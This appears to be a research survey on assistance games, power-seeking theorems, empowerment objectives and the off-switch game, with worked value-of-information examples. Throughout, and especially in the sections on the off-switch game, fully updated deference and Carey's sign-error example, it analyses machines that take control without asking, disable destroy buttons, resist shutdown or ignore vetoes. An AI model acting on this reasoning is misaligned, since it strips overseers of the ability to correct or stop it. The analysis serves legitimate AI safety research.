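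A common unit, such as money, can help compare gains and losses across hypotheses. If the person would pay £10 for the machine to take the power under one hypothesis, and £200 to prevent it under the other, the losses are 20 times the gains in pounds. This works if a pound matters equally to her under both hypotheses. The value of ordinary things like money may be the same under hypotheses that differ about power, but the designers have to choose the unit and defend their choice.

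Orbits avoid the problem because every member has the same numbers in a different arrangement, and therefore the same scale. This is another reason why counting the members of an orbit is a poor guide to a real posterior, whose hypotheses may differ in how much is at stake as well as in what they favour.

### Options in a person's hands

If the machine is uncertain about what a particular person wants, and she can act too, an option may be worth more when she controls it, because she already knows which reward function is right. Suppose either of them can run a workshop with two possible jobs, whose values to her are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. She would pick the better job, for an average value of 2/3. A machine that knows nothing about her preferences would get an average of 1/2.

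POWER assumes that the chooser knows the reward function before choosing, which is therefore a more natural assumption for the person than for the machine. If the machine used its own posterior to calculate POWER for the person's options, it would be estimating how much she could achieve with them. This fits Russell's result that a machine that doesn't know human preferences will expand what people can do.

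Skill matters too. Let $c$ be the share of a job's value that she manages to produce, where the machine would produce all of it. She does better than the uninformed machine if

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,c > \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c > \tfrac{3}{4}$$

so a machine that does the work more than a third better than she does should keep the workshop, even if it has to choose a job blindly. With ten jobs to choose from, her knowledge is worth more, and she only needs to produce 55% of each job's value.

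The comparison also depends on what the machine has learned. If it knows what one of the two jobs is worth to her, it expects 5/8, and she needs to be at least about 94% as productive as the machine. If it knows both values, she does better only if she is more productive. A machine that can do a hundred jobs gains nothing from the other ninety-eight while it is ignorant, but it would average 0.99 if it knew the value of every job. The case for leaving resources with people is therefore weakest when the machine is both far more capable than they are and well informed about their wishes.

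She could also choose the job and let the machine do it, which combines her knowledge with its skill. This works only if the machine treats her instruction as good evidence and keeps following instructions once it has the workshop.

The case for handing over resources can also fail if she usually picks the worse job or would use the workshop to harm someone whose interests also count. Mistakes by the machine strengthen the case. All the comparisons above use the machine's posterior, so a machine that overestimates how well it knows her will also overestimate how much good it can do with the workshop.

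### Helping someone who is still learning

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a robot that helps a person who doesn't yet know what she wants. The robot helps her choose among several slot machines, called arms, with unknown payouts. She learns from the payouts she receives, but the robot sees only which arms she chooses.

The researchers simulated several ways a person might learn, over 100,000 runs, and measured regret, the shortfall from always choosing the best arm. A robot with the correct model of how the person learns reduced regret for all four suboptimal learning strategies. A robot that assumed she already knew the best arm and departed from it only by random mistake could leave her worse off than no help at all, because it treated her experiments as evidence of what she wanted.

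A coauthor's later review, *summarizing and reviewing my earliest ml research paper 7*, lists the work's limitations as unrealistic models of people and the lack of any environment beyond the arms. But the basic difficulty would remain in a richer setting. If a person is still exploring, her actions are a weaker guide to her reward function, and her advantage over an uninformed machine shrinks.

### Building a house for someone else

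*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on assistance games. Earlier experiments used small grids and around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* uses a version of the video game Minecraft in which a person builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten types of block (including air), and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds 1 to the reward and each incorrect one subtracts 1, whoever makes it.

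The researchers first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, alongside a simulated person. Early in training, nearly everything the assistant built was wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. A machine that acts on averaged rewards would do the same if its average for every available block were negative. To get the assistant to build more, the researchers then rewarded it only for its own blocks. It still built just 3.5% of the house, and the simulated person took as many actions as she did alone.

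Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this change could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the person from acting so that it can act itself. Suppose she always places a block correctly and the assistant would get it right 90% of the time. If the assistant takes over, the shared reward for that block falls from 1 to an average of 0.8. But an assistant rewarded only for its own blocks gains 0.8 by taking over. Sharing the reward removes this incentive as long as she is the better builder. If she were right only 80% of the time, her average would be 0.6, and even an assistant with a shared reward would gain by taking over.

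The researchers' algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. One neural network predicts the goal and the person's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan. To simulate people realistically, the researchers recorded five volunteers over 18 building sessions and combined imitation of the volunteers' moves with planning.

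They compared the result with an assistant trained only to predict what a builder would do next, and with a version of it fine-tuned on an expert helper's moves. Each of the three worked with the simulated person, and these are the averages:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder's moves | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
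| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The assistant watched where the person outlined foundations, then dug them out. Like Alice's pie crust, this job needs little knowledge of the plan. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

In a study with real people, each participant built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-based assistant and with a human expert. On average, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-based assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

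This is good evidence that a machine can plan usefully under enormous uncertainty about a goal. It is weaker evidence about power, because the assistant and the person have the same abilities, and the game has no off switch and no resource that one could keep from the other.

In the recent paper *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study how much the assistant's ignorance reduces what it and a person achieve together in repeated games where the assistant sees only the person's actions. They define assistance regret as the gap between what the pair achieves and what the best pair of policies would have achieved in hindsight, and give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for such games.

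### Machines that aim to empower people

Some researchers reward a machine directly for increasing people's options, without inferring their goals. The usual measure of options is empowerment, which reflects how much a person's choice of action determines the state that follows. Turner and colleagues cite experiments with a two-player game in which an agent that minimised a person's empowerment behaved like an adversary. They also cite other experiments in which agents that maximised it were helpful.

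Du, Tiomkin and colleagues used this measure for assistance in *AvE* (2020). They argue that inferring a person's goal is hard when the possible goals are numerous or hard to list. Their assistant gets its ordinary reward, for things like avoiding collisions, plus the person's empowerment multiplied by an adjustable weight. They could calculate empowerment exactly only in simple environments and used an approximation elsewhere. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) points out that such methods had looked only one time step ahead, and offers one that looks further.

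Empowerment doesn't consider whether a person can use her options well. Heitzig and Potham replace it with a measure based on goals. For each goal $g$ that a person might have, the machine estimates $C_g$, her probability of reaching it, with a discount for delay. Her power in bits is

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

where $\zeta$ is above 1, so that reliable options count for more. Like POWER, this measure adds up how well someone could do under many goals and lets her behave differently for each. Unlike POWER, it allows for her mistakes.

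For example, if $\zeta = 2$ and we ignore delays, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, she can reach each outcome with probability one half and has 0 bits.

The machine then combines the power of different people in a way that protects the weakest. Under one of the settings Heitzig and Potham allow, no gain for three people who have 1 bit each could make up for taking away a fourth person's last bit. Under averaged reward, a large enough gain for the others would justify the loss.

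They prove how a machine with this objective would behave in several toy models. It would limit the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes with longer menus. With $\zeta = 2$, their formula gives a limit of about 18 options for someone who picks correctly between two options 95% of the time, even though she would get what she wanted from that menu only about 53% of the time. The machine would also ask for confirmation before obeying. It would ask once if the person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and values quick results only slightly more than slow ones.

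In another model, the machine can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most settings of the model, it disables the destroy button, because losing its help would permanently reduce the person's power. It leaves the pause button enabled unless the person is too likely to use either button or depends too heavily on its help. So a machine can resist shutdown even if it cares only about what people can do. A more capable machine has a stronger reason to resist, because people lose more without it.

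Heitzig and Potham expect other side effects but haven't proved them. A machine that does research for people might gain more power than they do, because only the machine can understand some of the findings. It might also mislead people about one another's plans if false beliefs would help those people reach their goals. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) reports a learning experiment in a small grid world. The paper finds the approach promising, but calls for tests in large environments with real people and for independent attempts to make it fail.

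The measure also shares a problem with the theorems, which is that it depends on how a modeller lists the possible goals. If a hundred kinds of sleep count as a hundred goals, a machine could calculate that offering someone a hundred beds gives her 6.6 bits of power. Heitzig and Potham recognise that a convenient choice of goals or of detail in the world model could lead to wishful thinking.

They also suggest a compromise with assistance games. The machine would start with no information about what people want and weight each possible goal by a probability that it updates as it observes them. Access to a hundred beds would then add little to its estimate of someone's power if that person is plainly trying to stay awake.

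## What asking is worth when most value hypotheses favour power

A machine that thinks it should probably acquire some power can do so at once, or it can first ask someone who knows whether it should. It has a reason to ask only if the answer might change what it does. If it gives 99% probability to hypotheses that favour acquiring the power, asking may be worth almost nothing or a great deal, depending on how bad acquiring it would be if one of the remaining hypotheses were true.

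### The value of an answer

Let $A(R)$ be the reward the machine expects under hypothesis $R$ if it acquires the power. Let $D(R)$ be the reward it expects if it defers, which means leaving the power with people or letting them shut it down. Both figures include the benefit of anything the machine will learn later. A machine that can't ask gets the better of the two averages, while a machine that finds out which option is better gets the average of the better options. The value of information is the difference:

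$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(A, D)\right] - \max\left(\mathbb{E}[A],\, \mathbb{E}[D]\right)$$

Suppose acquiring the power is better on average, so the machine would do it without asking. The answer then helps only under the dissenting hypotheses, where it lets the machine defer instead. If these have a total probability of $q$, and acquiring the power costs an average of $L$ under them, asking is worth exactly $qL$. If deferring is better on average, the answer helps only under the other hypotheses, and asking is worth $(1-q)G$, where $G$ is their average gain from acquiring the power. Since $(1-q)G - qL$ is the average advantage of acquiring it, the smaller term is the right one in each case:

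$$\text{VOI} = \min\{\,qL,\ (1-q)G\,\} \;\leq\; qL$$

Asking is worth nothing when every hypothesis favours the same choice, because $q$ is 0 if they all favour acquiring the power and $(1-q)G$ is 0 if they all favour deferring. These figures are for a free and perfectly reliable answer. A vaguer answer is worth no more, because the machine could do just as well with a perfect one.

The power-seeking theorems don't make $q$ zero, because Turner and colleagues prove results about most reward functions, not all of them. A machine's posterior can still put all its weight on hypotheses that favour power, if its prior or its evidence has ruled out the rest.

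In some of Tarsney's results, all value hypotheses favour a position if it includes everything available from the alternative, with room to adjust. Near-absolute power comes closest to meeting this condition, since an agent that can bring about almost anything can satisfy almost any hypothesis about which outcomes are valuable. A machine that cares only about outcomes may therefore have the least reason to ask permission when it could gain the most control.

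### Two machines that would take control

Suppose a machine can bring about any of 1,000 outcomes, one of which is shutdown. The outcomes' values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If the machine takes control, it will learn all the values and then choose among the other 999 outcomes. The best of 999 such values averages 999/1,000, while shutdown averages 1/2, so the machine takes control if it can't ask.

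If it could first ask whether shutdown is the best outcome, it would get the best of all 1,000 values, which averages 1,000/1,001. Asking is therefore worth

$$\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}001} - \frac{999}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}001{,}000}$$

The bound gives the same figure. Shutdown is best with probability 1/1,000, and when it is, its value exceeds that of the next-best outcome by an average of 1/1,001. With $N$ outcomes in all, asking is worth $1/(N(N+1))$, which is 1/20 for four outcomes. Adding outcomes makes shutdown less likely to be best and reduces the average loss from not choosing it when it is.

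The question would be worth much more if the machine never learned the other values, because it would then have to pick one of the 999 outcomes blindly. Shutdown would be better than that outcome half the time, by an average of 1/3, so asking which was better would be worth 1/6. The hypotheses agree so closely about taking control because the machine expects to learn more later.

In the second case, a machine gets 0.9 if it defers and 1 if it takes control, except under the dissenting hypotheses, where taking control gives −10. If those hypotheses have a total probability of 0.5%, taking control is worth

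$$0.995 \times 1 + 0.005 \times (-10) = 0.945$$

so the machine takes control if it can't ask. If it can, it defers under the dissenting hypotheses and gets 0.9 instead of −10. Asking is worth 0.005 × 10.9 = 0.0545, more than half of what the machine hoped to gain by taking control.

Taking control is worth $1 - 11q$. Once $q$ exceeds about 0.91%, this falls below the 0.9 that deferring is worth, so the machine defers even without an answer. Asking is worth the most at that threshold, about 0.099, because the two options are then worth the same. With 2% dissent, asking is worth 0.098, now because the answer might permit the machine to take control.

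Dissent is five times as likely in the second case as in the first, but asking is worth about 55,000 times as much. This difference matters if asking delays the whole payoff by one step, which multiplies the payoff by the discount rate $\gamma$. The first machine then asks only if $\gamma$ is above 0.999999, while the second asks if $\gamma$ is above about 0.945. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first machine takes control immediately and the second waits for an answer.

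Most of the difference comes from the size of the loss. The first machine can't lose much because it has many independent chances to find something nearly as good as shutdown. In the second case, the hypotheses that disfavour power treat taking control as bad in itself, so nothing the machine does with that control makes up for it. Adding a similar penalty to the first case has the same effect. Suppose there is a 0.5% probability that taking control lowers the value of each of the 999 outcomes by 10. The machine would still take control without an answer, but asking would now be worth about 0.0475.

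So a designer can't tell whether a machine will ask just by counting its hypotheses that favour power. The designer would also need to know how much the machine could lose if those hypotheses were wrong, and whether its other options would lead to the same loss.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple version of this choice. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know the action's utility $U$ to a person. It can act without asking her, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she can let it act or switch it off. She knows $U$, so if she is rational, she lets the robot act only when $U$ isn't negative.

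The robot's incentive to wait is the gain over its better alternative:

$$\Delta = \min\{\,\Pr(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0],\ \Pr(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,\}$$

This is the value-of-information formula with $A = U$ and $D = 0$. The incentive $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is strictly positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both the action being good and the action being bad. If the robot is certain that the action is good, $\Delta$ is 0, and the robot is indifferent between waiting and bypassing her, provided it is also certain that she will never make a mistake.

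The robot has a reason to wait because the person's choice gives it information about $U$. If it expected her to switch it off with the same probability whatever $U$ was, waiting would be no better than the better of acting and switching itself off. Her veto is therefore worth something to the robot only if its hypotheses about $U$ differ on whether it should act and also imply different responses from her.

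When the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution, the incentive to wait grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks as the mean moves away from 0. For example, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the action has about a 16% chance of being bad, and waiting is worth 0.083. Halving the standard deviation lowers the chance to about 2.3% and the value of waiting to about 0.004.

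Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that received a noisy signal of a person's preferences. The robot was most useful to her when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. More uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Designers who exaggerated the dissent among the robot's value hypotheses would therefore make it more deferential but less competent.

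### When people answer wrongly

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questions whether the robot can count on an accurate answer. He adapts an example from Russell in which an assistant, Rob, considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is uniformly distributed between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking first is worth 40.5 because it avoids a 10% chance of booking a hotel she would dislike, at an average loss of 5.

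Now suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability $\epsilon$, whichever way she feels. Rob may mishear her, or she may lie or deceive herself. If Rob has to do as she says, asking is worth $40.5 - 41\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is above about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking.

More generally, deferring to a fallible answer beats acquiring power outright only if

$$\epsilon < \frac{qL}{qL + (1-q)G}$$

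A correct veto saves $L$ under the dissenting hypotheses, and a mistaken one costs $G$ under the others. The highest error rate a machine will tolerate varies enormously between the examples:

| Example | Probability of dissent | Average loss under dissent | Value of a perfect answer | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent outcomes | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1 in 500,000 |
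| Alice's hotel | 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| Control that might cost 10.9 | 0.5% | 10.9 | 0.0545 | 35% |

The hotel's figures are in different units from the others, but changing the units wouldn't affect the error rates. Rob stops deferring at such a low error rate because Alice loses an average of 45 from a wrong veto and only 5 from a wrong approval. In the last example, the loss from a wrong veto is just 0.1, so the machine defers to a person who is wrong a third of the time.

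Neth points out that one can construct a failure for any error rate above zero by making Rob more confident. This works because the limit falls to zero as $q$ does, and it rules out any guarantee of deference. It is a smaller problem for a machine whose few doubts are about disasters. Neth's high-stakes example is a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If Rob is confident enough that people want this, it goes ahead without asking, but the confidence it needs depends on how bad it thinks an unwanted orange sky would be.

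Neth also distinguishes learning from deferring. If Rob can hear Alice's answer and then decide for itself, asking can't make its decision worse on average. But at an error rate of 2%, Rob would book the hotel whatever she said, so listening to her is worth exactly as much as not listening. Doing as she says is worth slightly less, which means that an agent with an incentive to ask may have no incentive to obey.

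When all the value hypotheses agree, any chance of human error is enough to make deferring the worse choice for the machine. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a machine with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to a person whose judgement is imperfect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what to do and good reason to doubt the toddler's judgement, so they think it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

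Real people make some errors more often than others. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that it depends on only five statistics. A designer could therefore predict whether such a robot would wait without describing every hypothesis, though estimating those statistics for a real system could still be difficult.

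A person may also say no because she lacks information. Suppose she vetoes the machine's plan to use a bridge because she thinks the bridge is rotten, but the machine has just inspected it and found it sound. Her veto is then weak evidence about her values. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies cases where the person and the machine each see only part of the situation, and finds that this gives the machine new incentives to disable its off switch. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a machine in an assistance game would reliably accept shutdown. Two of them are that the machine knows what the person has observed and that she never requests shutdown unnecessarily.

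### Asking whether and asking how

So far the machine has asked whether to acquire power. It might instead ask what to do with the power, and its hypotheses can disagree completely about that while agreeing that it should acquire it. The following table separates the two questions for three machines, two of which are versions of the corridor machine with a reward of 1 for the right place:

| Machine | No answers | Will learn how to use the power | Also learns whether to acquire it |
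|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, shutdown and each job at 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1,000 independent outcomes | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.999001 |
| Corridor, each job at one-third, shutdown at zero | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

The machine with 1,000 outcomes has a strong incentive to ask people questions, since their answers are worth almost 0.5 to it. Nearly all of that value comes from learning which of the 999 outcomes they want, and almost none comes from learning whether it should have taken control. Anyone who saw it asking lots of questions about people's preferences might therefore mistakenly conclude that it was deferential.

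The last machine is in the same position as the paperclip-making AI in Astral Codex Ten's dialogue. The people in the dialogue argue that the AI can't be sure of their favourite colour unless it lets them switch it off. The AI asks them, they say red, and it no longer has that reason to let them switch it off. Its uncertainty about colour gave them some influence over the colour but none over whether it made paperclips.

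A machine that expects an answer about use can acquire power first and ask later. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an assistant that will learn the true reward function at some later time. They prove that its expected reward per step, $v$, splits into two parts:

$$v = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i \bar R(s_i)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\,\text{POWER}(s_t,\gamma)\right]$$

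Here $t$ is the time when the person reveals the reward function, $s_i$ is the state at step $i$, and $\bar R$ is the average reward over the assistant's hypotheses. The first part is the reward the assistant expects to earn while it waits, and the second is how well it will be able to pursue the revealed reward function. If $\bar R$ is the same in every state, the assistant's actions affect only the second part, so it moves towards states with more POWER.

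This can be innocent. The paper's examples are a driver who waits for the next booking within easy reach of many likely customers, and a restaurant that prepares for a range of orders. But in the model, nothing the assistant does can delay or prevent the answer. The paper warns that a real assistant might stop people from correcting it, or go so far away that they can't easily reach it. An assistant that expected this to keep it from getting the answer would have a reason to stay within reach that the formula leaves out.

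### When it is costly to ask later

Asking later works well if the machine can undo what it has done. If the machine with 0.5% dissent can take control, learn that this was wrong and then recover a share $r$ of the 10.9 it has lost, asking beforehand is worth only $0.0545(1-r)$ more than asking afterwards. A machine that believes it can fully repair any damage therefore has no reason to ask first. If the delay from asking beforehand reduces value by 0.01, asking first is worthwhile only if more than about 18% of the 10.9 is lost permanently.

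The machine also relies on its hypotheses to judge what it can repair. People might mind having lost control for a day even if they get everything back. If no hypothesis includes that objection, the machine will treat taking control as something it can try and then fully undo.

Acquiring power could also cost the machine its informants. Suppose the corridor machine is certain that it should do one of the three jobs, and gives each a probability of one-third. Forcing the door carries a probability $h$ that nobody will be able or willing to answer it afterwards, in which case it has to guess. If it enters first and asks later, it expects

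$$(1-h) + \tfrac{1}{3}h = 1 - \tfrac{2}{3}h$$

If asking first reduces the agent's payoff by 1%, the agent asks first whenever $h$, the chance of losing the people who could answer, exceeds 1.5%.

But the agent is waiting to hear which job to do, and once it knows, it forces the door anyway. Its need for information protects people only while it still has questions for them, and only if it can't get the answers elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the second limit. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$. If there were other sources, they write, the robot might disable its off switch, consult those sources and then decide. *The Veto Variable* describes deference as dependent on this "information architecture", that is, on where else the robot could look.

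### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed this limit into the problem of fully updated deference. In this problem, an AI that is uncertain about its goal resists shutdown now because it expects to learn the goal later.

Suppose people reach for the off switch and the AI is left with two hypotheses about its goal, each with a probability of 50%. It gets 1 for pursuing the right goal and 0 for pursuing the wrong one. If it lets itself be shut down, people will pursue whichever goal is right and achieve 0.6. Guessing has an expected value of 0.5, so the AI prefers shutdown to guessing. However, it could also avoid shutdown, find out which goal is right and then get 1. Avoiding shutdown is therefore better under both hypotheses, even though they favour completely different actions afterwards.

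Adding a hypothesis under which resisting shutdown is wrong can change this. Suppose it has probability $q$, and that under it resisting is worth −10 and accepting is still worth 0.6. If the AI has no way to ask, it accepts shutdown once $q$ is above about 3.6%. At $q = 1\%$ it would resist, but finding out first whether resistance was wrong would be worth 0.106. The person's reaching for the switch may already be evidence about this, provided the AI expects her to do so more often if resistance is wrong.

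Russell's replies to Yudkowsky, published on Astral Codex Ten, rely on this kind of dissent. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI wants to stay on and keep observing. Russell accepts that the AI needn't ask permission if this is certain to be harmless, but he doesn't see why anyone would mind. If staying on might use scarce resources or block a railway line, the AI can't be certain that people will allow it, so it has a reason to ask. He thinks the AI could be certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every alternative zero probability, for example with a prior that allows only that people want the universe tiled with paperclips in one of three colours.

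Yudkowsky answers that the AI doesn't have to be certain before it stops asking. It stops when it no longer expects to find evidence worth looking for. It then maximises the average of its remaining hypotheses, and he expects that under any learning rule anyone now knows how to write down, that average will be far from what people value. The bound $qL$ doesn't protect people from this, because it gives the value of a perfect answer. If no answer the AI could get would distinguish the dissenting hypotheses from the others, asking is worth nothing to it, however large $qL$ is.

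Russell is right that a machine would need an unusually narrow prior for all its hypotheses to agree on something terrible, but Yudkowsky is also right that a broad prior isn't enough if the evidence can't distinguish between the hypotheses or the machine misinterprets it. Russell also considers a prior that excludes people's true values but includes a close substitute. He argues that if pursuing the substitute gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, it would probably still serve them far better than their own efforts. This is plausible when the error loses 0.1% of the value, but the argument doesn't cover a small error in the description of values that loses nearly all of it.

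### Agreement caused by a bug

A programming error can also make hypotheses agree when they shouldn't. In Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 to a person and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. She knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, and the machine thinks each is equally likely. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for the assistance game.)

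If the machine has the right formula, the risky action is worth 2 under one of its two hypotheses and −50 under the other, so without an answer it takes the safe action and gets 1. If it learns $\theta$ first, it gets 2 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages 1.5, so asking is worth 0.5.

Carey then supposes a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which changes the formula to $2 + 52\theta$. The risky action now appears to be worth either 2 or 54, so both hypotheses favour it. The machine still has the correct 50% probability for each value of $\theta$, and it may learn the true value from the person's instructions, but nothing she tells it about $\theta$ can change its choice. When $\theta$ is 1, it ignores her and she loses 50. This happens in 5% of cases, so her expected loss is 2.5, which is more than the most she can gain from the game.

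Adding an off switch doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it, because shutting down is worth less than the risky action under both of its mistaken hypotheses. Carey also considers a machine hard-coded to shut down on command. The person can order the safe action first, then order shutdown if the machine disobeys. She gets 1 when the formula is right and 0 when it is wrong, an average of 0.9.

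That rule works only if the machine can't avoid the state where the switch operates. The faulty machine assumes that people occasionally give random orders. It is sure that shutdown would be a mistake, so even a small chance of a random shutdown order leads it to avoid that state if it can.
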